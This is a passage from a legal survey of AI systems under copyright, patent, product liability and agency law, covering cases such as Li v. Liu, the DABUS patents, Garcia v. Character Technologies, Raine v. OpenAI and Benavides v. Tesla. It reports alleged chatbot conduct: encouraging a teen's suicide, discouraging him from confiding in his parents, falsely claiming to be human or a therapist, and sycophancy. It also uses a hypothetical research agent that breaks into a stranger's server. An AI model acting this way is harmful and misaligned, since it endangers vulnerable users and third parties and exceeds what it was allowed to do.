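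The Office gives Allen's comparison with a camera too little credit in one respect, since neither a photographer nor a prompter has to determine every detail. But a photographer can see the scene before pressing the button, while Allen could see his picture only after Midjourney had made it, and then accepted it or asked for another.

The laboratory in the running example has the same problem with its research report, because the agent chose the sources, the structure and the sentences. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, describe two researchers who ask a research agent about climate policy and get differently structured reports, one centred on economic models and the other on political feasibility. Under the Office's test, this variation suggests that the request did not determine the expression. The laboratory would own the copyright in whatever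 its staff rewrote or creatively arranged. A competitor that obtained the rest could copy it without infringing copyright, though copying it might still breach a contract or a duty of confidence.

### A prompted picture in Beijing

The Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in *Li v. Liu* in November 2023. Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a realistic picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu used the picture, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem on a blog. The court held that the picture was a work, that Li was its author and that Liu had infringed Li's rights. It ordered an apology and 500 yuan in damages, about $70.

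Applying Chinese law, the judges agreed with their American counterparts that an AI model cannot be an author. They held that a person who generates a picture with one is using a tool. They also ruled out the model's developer, because the developer had not set out to make this picture. The court found that Li, the remaining candidate, had made personal, aesthetic choices by selecting the prompts and their order, setting the technical parameters, and adjusting both after seeing the first results.

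The US Copyright Office would classify most of those steps as ideas and selection. Beijing and Washington both call the system a tool, so that label does not determine whether its user is an author. They disagree about how much of the result a person must decide. Stable Diffusion gives the Beijing view some support, because a user can fix the starting number for the software's random choices and get the same picture again from the same prompt, which someone rolling dice cannot do. But being able to repeat a picture does not mean the user decided what it would look like.

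Even after *Li v. Liu*, Chinese courts do not protect every image made by prompting an AI system. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused copyright protection for Midjourney images of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because their maker could not produce records showing what she had contributed.

### What counts as conceiving an invention

Patent law raises a similar question about control. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the application. In the United States, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in the inventor's mind.

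Suppose a chemist who uses no AI wants an enzyme that breaks down plastic bottles in cold water, and she plans to alter a known enzyme at random and test the variants. She has a goal and a research plan, but she has not yet conceived anything she can patent. Conception requires a particular solution, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could make it without long research. For a new substance, she must be able to distinguish it from other substances, usually by its structure, and know how to obtain it. *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) concerned the gene for a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that scientists might not conceive a gene until they have isolated it, because before then they know only what they hope it will do.

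Building and testing an invention is called reduction to practice, and people who do only that are not inventors. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a drug company had the idea of using a known compound, AZT, against HIV. Government scientists ran the tests that showed it worked against the virus in human cells. The Federal Circuit held that these scientists were not joint inventors, because the company's staff had already conceived the treatment, even though they did not yet know whether it would work.

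A chemist who finds an unexpected compound at the bottom of a flask by luck can still be its inventor, as long as she recognizes what she has found. The US definition of "inventor" covers people who "invented or discovered" something. This is useful to lawyers who want to patent AI output, because much of what a person does with such output is recognizing its value.

### The DABUS applications

Thaler owns another system, DABUS, which he says devised a food container with a fractal surface and a light that attracts attention by flashing in an unusual pattern. He began filing patent applications for both in 2018 and named DABUS as the inventor in many countries.

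In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human being can be an inventor under the US Patent Act. Congress defined an inventor as an "individual", which normally means a person, and elsewhere in the Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself". Thaler cited a provision that an invention's patentability does not depend on how it was made. The court answered that this provision concerns how people invent and does not override the definition of an inventor. It did not decide whether a person can patent an invention made with AI assistance, because Thaler had said he contributed nothing to the conception. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2023.

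In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor, which the Patents Act 1977 defines as the "actual deviser" of the invention, must be a natural person. It also rejected Thaler's argument that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court held that this rule about physical property does not extend to inventions, and that the Act gives a machine's owner no such right. Lord Kitchin added that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who "used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool", and that the outcome might well have been different if he had.

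In Germany, Thaler's fallback was to name himself as the inventor, described as the person who had prompted his AI system, DABUS, to create the invention. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that a machine cannot be named as an inventor, but it let the application go ahead on this fallback. The court said that a human can be the inventor even if an AI system found the solution, provided the human contribution significantly influenced the overall result. It did not decide how much influence is enough. The decision does not prove that Thaler met the standard, since the German patent office does not check whether the named inventor is the real one.

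In July 2021, South Africa granted a patent that named the AI system DABUS as the inventor. The country's patent office checks only an application's paperwork, not whether it deserves a patent, and it gave no reasons for its decision. The grant is therefore weak evidence of how South African law treats AI inventors, though news reports treated it as a breakthrough. A court could still revoke the patent. The same month, a judge in Australia considered whether an AI system can be an inventor and ruled that it can, but five appeal judges unanimously reversed that decision in 2022.

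The German application covers the food container, one of the inventions at issue in the US and British decisions, and involves the same machine. The result differed because Thaler was willing to be listed on the form as a person who had used the machine.

### From joint inventor to laboratory equipment

These rulings left the US Patent and Trademark Office to decide how its examiners should treat a person who invents with AI. In its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* of February 2024, the Office applied the test for joint inventors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998) to a person working with an AI system. Under that test, each joint inventor must contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice, make a contribution that is not trivial compared with the whole, and do more than explain the existing state of the art to the others. The Office required a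 human to have contributed significantly to each of a patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers.

Under the 2024 guidance, a person did not become an inventor by owning or supervising an AI system, or by handing it a problem, though designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be enough. Recognizing the value of the output was not necessarily enough, especially if that value would be obvious to anyone in the field. Someone who built or trained a system to solve one specific problem could be an inventor of the solution.

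In November 2025 the Office withdrew all of this. The replacement guidance compares AI systems to "laboratory equipment, computer software, research databases" and other aids to research. A joint-inventor test makes no sense for one person and a piece of equipment, so examiners now use the *Pannu* factors only when several people may be joint inventors. For a person who works alone with AI, they ask, as usual, whether that person conceived the invention.

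The new guidance could not change the definition of conception, which comes from the courts, but it did change the test for a lone inventor, from whether the person contributed significantly to whether the person had the complete idea. Many lawyers welcomed the guidance as friendlier to applicants, and in practice it probably is, because examiners presume that the named inventors are the true ones and no longer weigh the AI's contribution. Read literally, though, it is stricter than the 2024 test, under which a person could supply a significant part of an idea and leave the rest to the AI. If the AI is only equipment, it cannot supply any part of a conception, so one person, or several together, must conceive the whole idea.

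### Who invented the enzyme

In the running example, the agent proposed an enzyme whose structure nobody at the laboratory had thought of. Whether anyone can patent it depends on what the staff did, and the guidance is clear only in extreme cases.

| What people did | Under the February 2024 guidance | Under the November 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Designed the search and understood the result | Probably inventors | Probably inventors |
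| Only recognized the result | Probably not inventors | Unclear |
| Neither | No inventor | No inventor |

Suppose first that a biochemist at the laboratory designed the search. She chose a family of enzymes, worked out that a wider pocket at one site should let them grip plastic, told the agent which positions to vary, and set the criteria for choosing among the candidates. The agent then calculated the winning sequence. Under the 2024 test, her contribution was significant. Under the current test, she had only a research plan until the agent produced the sequence, but she then understood what it was and why it should work, and her own reasoning had led to it. A chemist who uses a robot to screen thousands of compounds is in much the same position.

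In the example as it stands, the laboratory did less. It asked the agent to look into enzymes that break down plastic, and a scientist then read the proposal and saw that it was valuable. If a colleague had sent the scientist the same document, with the sequence, a way to make the enzyme and its use, the colleague would be the inventor. The 2025 guidance rules out treating the agent like that colleague, because it classes the agent as equipment, but it does not settle whether someone who reads a complete idea has conceived it. The case of the chemist and her flask suggests that they have. But the chemist had to work out for herself what the substance in the flask was and what it was for, so the comparison becomes weaker the more of that information the agent's document provides.

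Finally, suppose that nobody read the proposal. The agent sent the sequence to an automated laboratory, which made the enzyme and stored the results. No person has had the idea, so there is no inventor. If the agent also published the sequence, patent offices would judge later applications against it, and it could prevent anyone from patenting the enzyme. If the file stayed private, the first scientist to open it would be in the same uncertain position as the scientist who only recognized the result.

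A discovery in nature would be an even harder case. Suppose the laboratory had used hundreds of agents to search DNA databases for enzymes that cut DNA, and the agents had found a natural enzyme system whose function nobody knew.

That gap would make a patent harder to get even before anyone asked who the inventor was. US law requires a patentable invention to have a specific practical use, and the Supreme Court held in *Brenner v. Manson* (1966) that a chemical process does not qualify merely because its product might turn out to be useful in research. The Court held in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013) that isolating a natural stretch of DNA does not make it patentable. A patent would more likely cover an altered version of the system or a way of using it to edit cells. Whoever developed either of these could have a good claim to be an inventor, even though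 the agents had found the starting material.

If the agents worked that out too, the outcome would depend on how much the laboratory's staff had guided them, since that would be the staff's best claim to be inventors. A company that advertises how little its researchers did is therefore providing evidence against its own patent. If the idea had instead come from another team's unpublished work, the staff would not be its inventors however closely they had directed the agents, because a person cannot conceive an idea they took from someone else.

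### Results without an owner

Treating AI as a tool can therefore leave a valuable picture or enzyme with no owner. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who represented Thaler in Washington, has long argued that this is a mistake. He says that patents on AI output would encourage people to build and use inventive machines, and that requiring a human inventor encourages people to claim credit for work they did not do.

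Millett replied in the copyright case that machines do not respond to incentives, and that people can still get protection for what they create with AI's help. She added that copyright exists mainly to benefit the public, which can use an unowned picture at once. The public also benefits from an unowned enzyme, and if agents can find one in a day, 20 years' exclusivity may be a lot to promise for something that would have appeared anyway. Once every laboratory has similar agents, a patent office might call such an enzyme obvious, and then no inventor, human or AI, could patent it.

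This reply is much weaker for medicines. An agent may find a promising molecule cheaply, but the clinical trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that pays for them will want to stop competitors from selling the drug. Here the incentive is for the investor, so Abbott's argument does not depend on rewarding the machine. Governments can also provide this incentive without patents. US law already bars generic copies of a new drug for a period after approval, whether or not a patent covers it, though for most drugs that period is much shorter than a patent's term.

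A legislature could also give a person the rights to what an AI system produces without calling the system its creator. The UK did this in 1988, when Parliament gave the copyright in computer-generated works with no human author to whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for their creation. In December 2024, the British government opened a consultation that asked whether to keep the rule. Mukherjee and Chang want a similar rule for patents, which would record the person who directs the AI as the inventor even if the decisive insight came from the system. This rule would remove the need to identify a moment of human conception, but it would also give 20-year monopolies to people who had only asked the system a good question.

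Abbott's worry about false credit is the hardest to answer. The Patent Office seldom investigates who invented something, and the current guidance gives applicants little reason to volunteer that an agent did most of the work. The question is more likely to come up years later, when the patent owner sues a competitor and the competitor's lawyers demand the laboratory's records. Those records are often incomplete when the work was done with human colleagues, but an agent may have logged every prompt and step, including when the enzyme's sequence first appeared and whether anyone at the laboratory had thought of it before then.

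## AI systems as products that can be defective

The US Patent Office now compares an AI system to laboratory equipment, which rules it out as an inventor. If a laboratory centrifuge flies apart because its rotor is too weak, an injured technician can sue the manufacturer under product liability law, sometimes without proving that anyone was careless. People who blame a chatbot or a driver-assistance system for an injury want to sue on the same basis. The companies tend to answer that their software is not a product, or that the person using it was at fault.

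### What counts as a defect

US law recognizes three kinds of product defect.

| Kind of defect | In a ladder | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | One ladder has a cracked rung | One server runs a corrupted copy of the model |
| Design | Every ladder has rungs that are too thin | Every copy keeps a user in crisis talking instead of directing them to help |
| Warning | The label leaves out the weight limit | The developer knows of a risk to children and does not tell parents |

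Manufacturing defects attract the strictest liability. The maker of a cracked ladder must pay for a resulting fall, however careful it was. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the usual reasons: the manufacturer is in the best position to test its goods, it can spread the cost of accidents through prices or insurance, and an injured customer would struggle to prove what went wrong in production. But copies of a program are normally identical, so claims about AI nearly always concern design or warnings.

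A design claim is harder to judge because no correctly made copy exists to compare the product with. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. Suppose a guard would add $20 to the cost of a saw and prevent one $50,000 injury for every 1,000 saws sold. Fitting 1,000 guards would cost $20,000 and avoid $50,000 of harm, so a saw without one is probably defective. If the guard also stopped the saw from cutting thick timber, that loss would count against the guard.

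Most US courts use some form of risk-utility test for design, according to Sharkey. The third Restatement, an influential 1998 summary of the law, would require claimants to identify a "reasonable alternative design", but few courts have gone that far. Florida and California, where the best-known AI cases arose, are more generous to claimants. Florida's Supreme Court chose the consumer-expectations test in 2015. In California a claimant can use either test, and once she shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California judges reserve the consumer-expectations test for products that people know from everyday experience, so the parties are likely to argue over whether a chatbot qualifies.

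### Why software was treated as a service or as information

These tests apply only to products. The Restatement provision that Florida follows doesn't define "product", and its examples include cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts also wanted to avoid imposing strict liability on doctors, architects and accountants, who sell their own judgement, and a programmer who wrote software for one customer seemed much like an architect. The usual compromise is to treat custom software as a service and off-the-shelf software as a product. Sharkey thinks ChatGPT is a product because OpenAI sells everyone the same underlying system, while an agent trained on one law firm's files might be closer to a service.

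Claims over defective information have been even harder to win. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable because the ideas in a book, unlike its paper and print, are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart directly, like an instrument. Sharkey notes that someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom, and doubts that liability should depend on whether the system's answer is more like a chart or a book.

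Whether an AI system is classed as a product or a service affects what an injured person has to prove. If it is a service, she has to show that the provider owed her a duty of care and behaved unreasonably. If it is a product, she has to show a defect, and she may also be able to sue the supplier of a defective component. Lawyers for injured people usually plead both kinds of claim. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

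In design cases, though, the "product" label may matter less than it seems, because a company that leaves out an inexpensive safeguard has usually been careless as well. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a young woman blamed features such as endless scrolling for her depression, and a California jury found in her favour in March 2026. The law firm Epstein Becker Green calls the verdict a "watershed moment" for applying product liability thinking to algorithms, but the jury decided the case as negligence. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had dismissed strict product liability claims from this group of cases in 2023, partly because she thought that body of law assumes a product is "a static thing".

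### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent ruling on whether a chatbot can be a defective product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, and app stores then listed it as suitable for children aged 12 and over. His mother alleged that he fell in love with a bot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family, left the basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the bot. The judge had to accept her allegations as true at that stage of the case.

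The bots were built to seem human: they stuttered, wrote "Uhm", and displayed the moving dots of someone typing. Many insisted they were real people when a user asked. Some of Sewell's conversations were sexual, and one bot presented itself as a licensed therapist. His parents took away his phone in February 2024 because of his behaviour. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys bot what it would think if he could "come home right now". The bot replied, "please do my sweet king", and moments later he took his own life.

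Megan Garcia, his mother, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot. She alleged product defects and negligence, among other claims. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. They argued mainly that the First Amendment protected the bot's words and that the app was a service.

#### The free-speech defence

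The company based its defence on its users' right to receive speech rather than on any right of its own to speak. Conway accepted that it could assert the users' right on their behalf, much as a beer seller had been allowed to challenge a law restricting its customers. In a footnote she added that the chatbot itself has no constitutional rights because it is not a "person".

The defendants compared the bots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects because games communicate ideas. Conway replied that they had not explained how the two were alike. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves an AI model to decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought the chatbot was more like that example, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech at that stage of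 the case.

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks she was plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real doubt is who is speaking. The free-speech group FIRE points to the developers. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that they make expressive decisions when they code, train and fine-tune a model, and that the output carries those decisions to the user.

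FIRE's argument is stronger than the analogy with video games, but a developer that claims a chatbot's words as its own expression will find it harder to argue that the user produced them, as OpenAI argued in Munich. Free speech also does not excuse everything a speaker says. Newspapers, for example, still pay damages for libel.

#### The ruling on products

Conway treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". She classed four complaints as product claims: the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, the lack of an option to exclude indecent content, and the decision to give the bots human mannerisms. She followed a Florida trial court that had treated Lyft's driver app as a product after a Lyft driver hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian claimed that the app made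 drivers look away from the road, which had nothing to do with any idea the app expressed.

Goldman calls the division "nonsensical", since nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. He is right about some of the items on Conway's list. Having a bot write "Uhm" so that it seems nervous, for example, is both a design choice and an expression. But age checks and buttons for reporting problems are easy to separate from anything a bot says. Goldman's better argument against those items is constitutional, since courts may not be able to force a company to check its users' ages.

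Conway let all the claims continue except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, so the company owed a duty of care. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. Goldman worries that this could expose any developer that licenses its model to another company to liability.

She refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms were not in the court filings, and the companies settled related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas at the same time, according to the Associated Press (2026). The order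 binds no other court, but it has been influential. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats it as confirmation that courts are extending design-based claims from social media to AI.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

The Raines' case against OpenAI raises the same issues about a general-purpose chatbot. Their son Adam first used ChatGPT for homework. The Raines allege that it later encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They rely on the consumer-expectations test, according to the Minnesota law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

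Adam's parents also point to a safer design. OpenAI already had software that could block requests for copyrighted material, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the parents' claim that the company chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm. Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content. If that is correct, the software detected the danger, but OpenAI had not connected it to anything that would end the conversation.

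OpenAI's reply that the death resulted from "misuse" clearly treats ChatGPT as a tool. The company cites terms of use that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. Misuse is an established defence in product liability law, so a defendant can raise it without denying that it made a product. The defence generally defeats a claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. Foreseeable misuse may only reduce the damages. Carmakers, for example, have to design for drivers who speed, even though speeding is illegal.

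Foreseeability looks like a difficult point for OpenAI. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It published this six months after Adam died, so the Raines will still need to show what OpenAI knew or should have known earlier. OpenAI has a better defence on causation, where it points to ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help and says that Adam had risk factors long before he used it.

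A California court put *Raine* and eleven similar cases under one judge in February 2026. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by July, that the families' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) covered the San Francisco proceedings, it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

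### Nippon Life and the chatbot as a lawyer

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America treated ChatGPT as a service rather than a product when it sued OpenAI in Illinois on 4 March 2026. The case concerns a woman who had settled a disability claim against the insurer. She later asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was misleading her, dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to write many court filings in an attempt to reopen the case. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, abusing the court process and practising law without a licence. It seeks its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

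In its complaint, the insurer notes that ChatGPT passed the bar exam with a score of 297 but "has not been admitted to practice law" anywhere in the United States. The insurer is using the learner framing against OpenAI, suggesting that if the model studied law and passed the exam, the company should face the rules that apply to lawyers. But the score does not make the model a lawyer, and the insurer still has to show that OpenAI itself practised law by offering the service.

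Nippon Life had a practical reason to avoid a product liability claim. Strict liability covers injury and property damage, but US courts generally do not extend it to purely financial losses such as legal fees. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy made a similar licensing argument about a physical harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter alive.

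### Benavides v. Tesla

Chatbot cases have so far produced settlements and early rulings, but a case about a car has produced a verdict. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

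Tesla said McGee was solely responsible. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and the company had told drivers to stay alert. The plaintiffs accepted that he was careless. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers switch it on anywhere, did too little to check that they were watching the road, and promoted the system in a way that encouraged them to trust it.

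In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It awarded $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury found that Autopilot was both McGee's tool and Tesla's defective product, and divided the loss between McGee and Tesla. The plaintiffs' safer design would have restricted where the system could switch on and monitored the driver better. A jury can understand those changes without any knowledge of machine learning, so the plaintiffs did not have to explain how Autopilot's neural networks process a camera image.

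### The European Union's new directive

Judges in the United States are deciding case by case whether software is a product, while the European Union has answered the question by legislation. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 product liability directive, lists software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

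Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Liability is strict, but the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Information still does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had mistakenly printed "hours" instead of "minutes" in advice on how long to leave grated horseradish on the skin. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that the answer was information, while the injured user could argue that the software that generated it was defective. The directive's wording gives the user a good argument, but courts will have to decide.

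#### Learning as part of the product

Article 7 lists what a court must consider in deciding whether a product is defective. The list includes the effect of any ability the product has "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after it goes on sale. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

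One clause of European law treats an AI system as both a learner and a product. Learning doesn't excuse the manufacturer, who has to make it safe like any other property of the product. Under the preamble, if continuous learning substantially changes a system, the law treats the result as a new product that reaches the market on the day of the change.

The clause may apply to fewer systems than its wording suggests. A typical language model's weights do not change while people talk to it, although the developer may release an updated version every few weeks. The directive deals with these updates through the manufacturer's control over the product. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The new rules remove that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update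 within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still update its model remains responsible for it after release.

#### Help with proof

The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Suppose a patient claims that a medical AI app injured her by recommending the wrong dose. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also presumes a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

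One more presumption could matter most for AI. It applies when the patient has received the evidence but still finds it excessively difficult to prove her case because the technology is so complex. If she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume it, and can presume the causal link in the same way. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

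A developer can also argue that no scientific knowledge available at the time could have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence will be difficult to use when the defect is unpredictable behaviour in general, because every developer knows that models behave unpredictably.

Only human beings can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data that is not used purely for work. In the running example, the company whose server the research agent broke into could not claim under it.

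#### Transposition, and an American bill

Member states have to turn a directive into national law, and they have moved at different speeds. Germany's cabinet approved its bill only in December 2025, a year before the deadline. Delay matters to injured people because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a claimant who still loses out may have to seek compensation from the state.

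US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid that liability. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

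### Can anyone name the defect?

The main objection to applying product liability to AI systems is that it requires a defect, and nobody can point to one in a trained model. No single weight in a language model is the faulty part, as a thin rung might be in a ladder. A claimant would also struggle to describe a safer design, because retraining a model to behave better in one kind of conversation may make it behave worse in another.

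Many defect claims about AI systems do not concern the model's weights. The safer designs were an age check in *Garcia*, a cut-off for dangerous conversations in *Raine*, and a limit on where a driver could use the system in *Benavides*. Engineers add these features around a model and can specify them exactly. An injured person who relies on consumer expectations does not need to identify a safer design, and in California the manufacturer has the burden of justifying its design.

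When the complaint does concern the model's own behaviour, a claimant can compare its results with those of another version. Drug companies sometimes sell medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and courts judge the drugs by their effects on patients. A tester could similarly run the same thousand conversations on two versions of a model and count the dangerous replies. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days and restored the previous version. Anyone harmed by that update could easily identify the previous version as the safer design, since OpenAI had been using it the week before. The families in San Francisco make a related complaint about ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", though Adam Raine died before that update.

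Sharkey also argues that product liability can cope with a system that changes through use, because manufacturers already have duties after a sale. A drug company has to watch for side effects and revise its label, because use by millions of patients will reveal risks that a clinical trial missed. She compares AI developers to the company in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), which sold turbines without asbestos but knew that they would need asbestos parts. The Supreme Court held, under maritime law, that the company could have a duty to warn about parts that others added. A developer that learns its image model is being adapted to make abusive pictures might likewise have to act.

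These arguments only partly answer the objection. A model that refuses to discuss suicide might save one user but fail a nurse, a novelist or someone who badly needs to talk. A jury that has heard only about the death may give those other users too little weight. Counting dangerous replies shows which version is safer on average, but not that the safer version would have said something different to this user, or that he would have listened.

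A claimant would have the most difficulty when an AI system had found a way around its developer's restrictions. If the research agent that broke into a server had done this, the server's owner would need to show that some other design would have held it, and there might not be one. If the developer had instead given the agent unrestricted internet access, the owner could propose a list of approved sites as the safer design. The developer would reply that such a list would make a research agent much less useful, and a jury could weigh those arguments as it would for a saw.

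## AI systems in the law of agency

If a human researcher had broken into the stranger's server to get measurements for the laboratory, the server's owner could sue the laboratory as the researcher's employer without having to find a defect in anything. The laboratory would probably have to pay even if it had chosen and supervised the researcher carefully. This rule is part of the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts count as another's. Engineers also call the laboratory's AI system an agent, but the rule does not apply just because they use that word.

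### How a legal agent binds a principal

American courts often start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a non-binding companion to the Restatement on product liability. Under its definition of agency, the principal has to show that she wants the agent to act for her and under her control, and the agent has to agree. The agent then owes her loyalty in everything connected with the job.

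Suppose a shop owner asks her manager to order stock. The manager has actual authority to order whatever he reasonably believes she wants, based on what she has told him. If he orders 40 coats within that authority, the supplier has a contract with the owner.

The supplier can't see the owner's private instructions, so the law also recognizes apparent authority. An agent has this when an outsider reasonably believes the agent has authority because of something the principal said or did. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* discusses a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's record company sent an agent to hire singers for promotional recitals. The company had told him to promise them payment only out of each recital's takings, but he promised ordinary fees. The company had to pay the fees because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction. In a 2006 case, by contrast, a man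 with a Recovery Express email address bought scrap railway cars with a cheque for nearly $116,000, which bounced. Recovery Express did not have to pay, because a company email address, which even a night watchman may have, shows only that its user has some connection with the company.

A principal's liability for wrongs such as careless driving depends on whether the agent is an employee, meaning someone whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, however careful the employer was. The scope of employment covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes what lawyers call a frolic, an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

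English law makes a similar distinction. In 2014, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, angry about a disciplinary warning, put the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues online. Morrisons had given him the data to pass to its outside auditors, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the company was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

### Why a program cannot be a legal agent

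Under the Restatement, any person can ordinarily act as an agent, and "person" includes companies and governments. Even a child can make a contract on an adult's behalf that the child could not make on their own behalf. A computer program doesn't qualify, because it cannot hold rights or owe duties. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, puts a program in the same category as a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

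She applies this rule to malfunctions too. If a program does something that neither its designer nor its user expected, agency law treats the program like any other broken machine. The user cannot disown its behaviour as a frolic, as an employer might disown an employee's.

But classing the program as a machine also removes the employer's automatic liability, to which the frolic is an exception. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful, whereas the owner of a machine that hurts someone is usually liable only if the owner was careless. A laboratory that replaces a researcher with software may therefore reduce its liability. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think the law should prevent this.

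Desai (2026) quotes the Restatement's definition next to one from a standard AI textbook, in which a rational agent chooses the action likely to score best on some measure of performance. The textbook's agent doesn't need a principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that the two fields share a concern with incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with. In the running example, the supplier and the server's owner are third parties.

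### Contracts that no human reads

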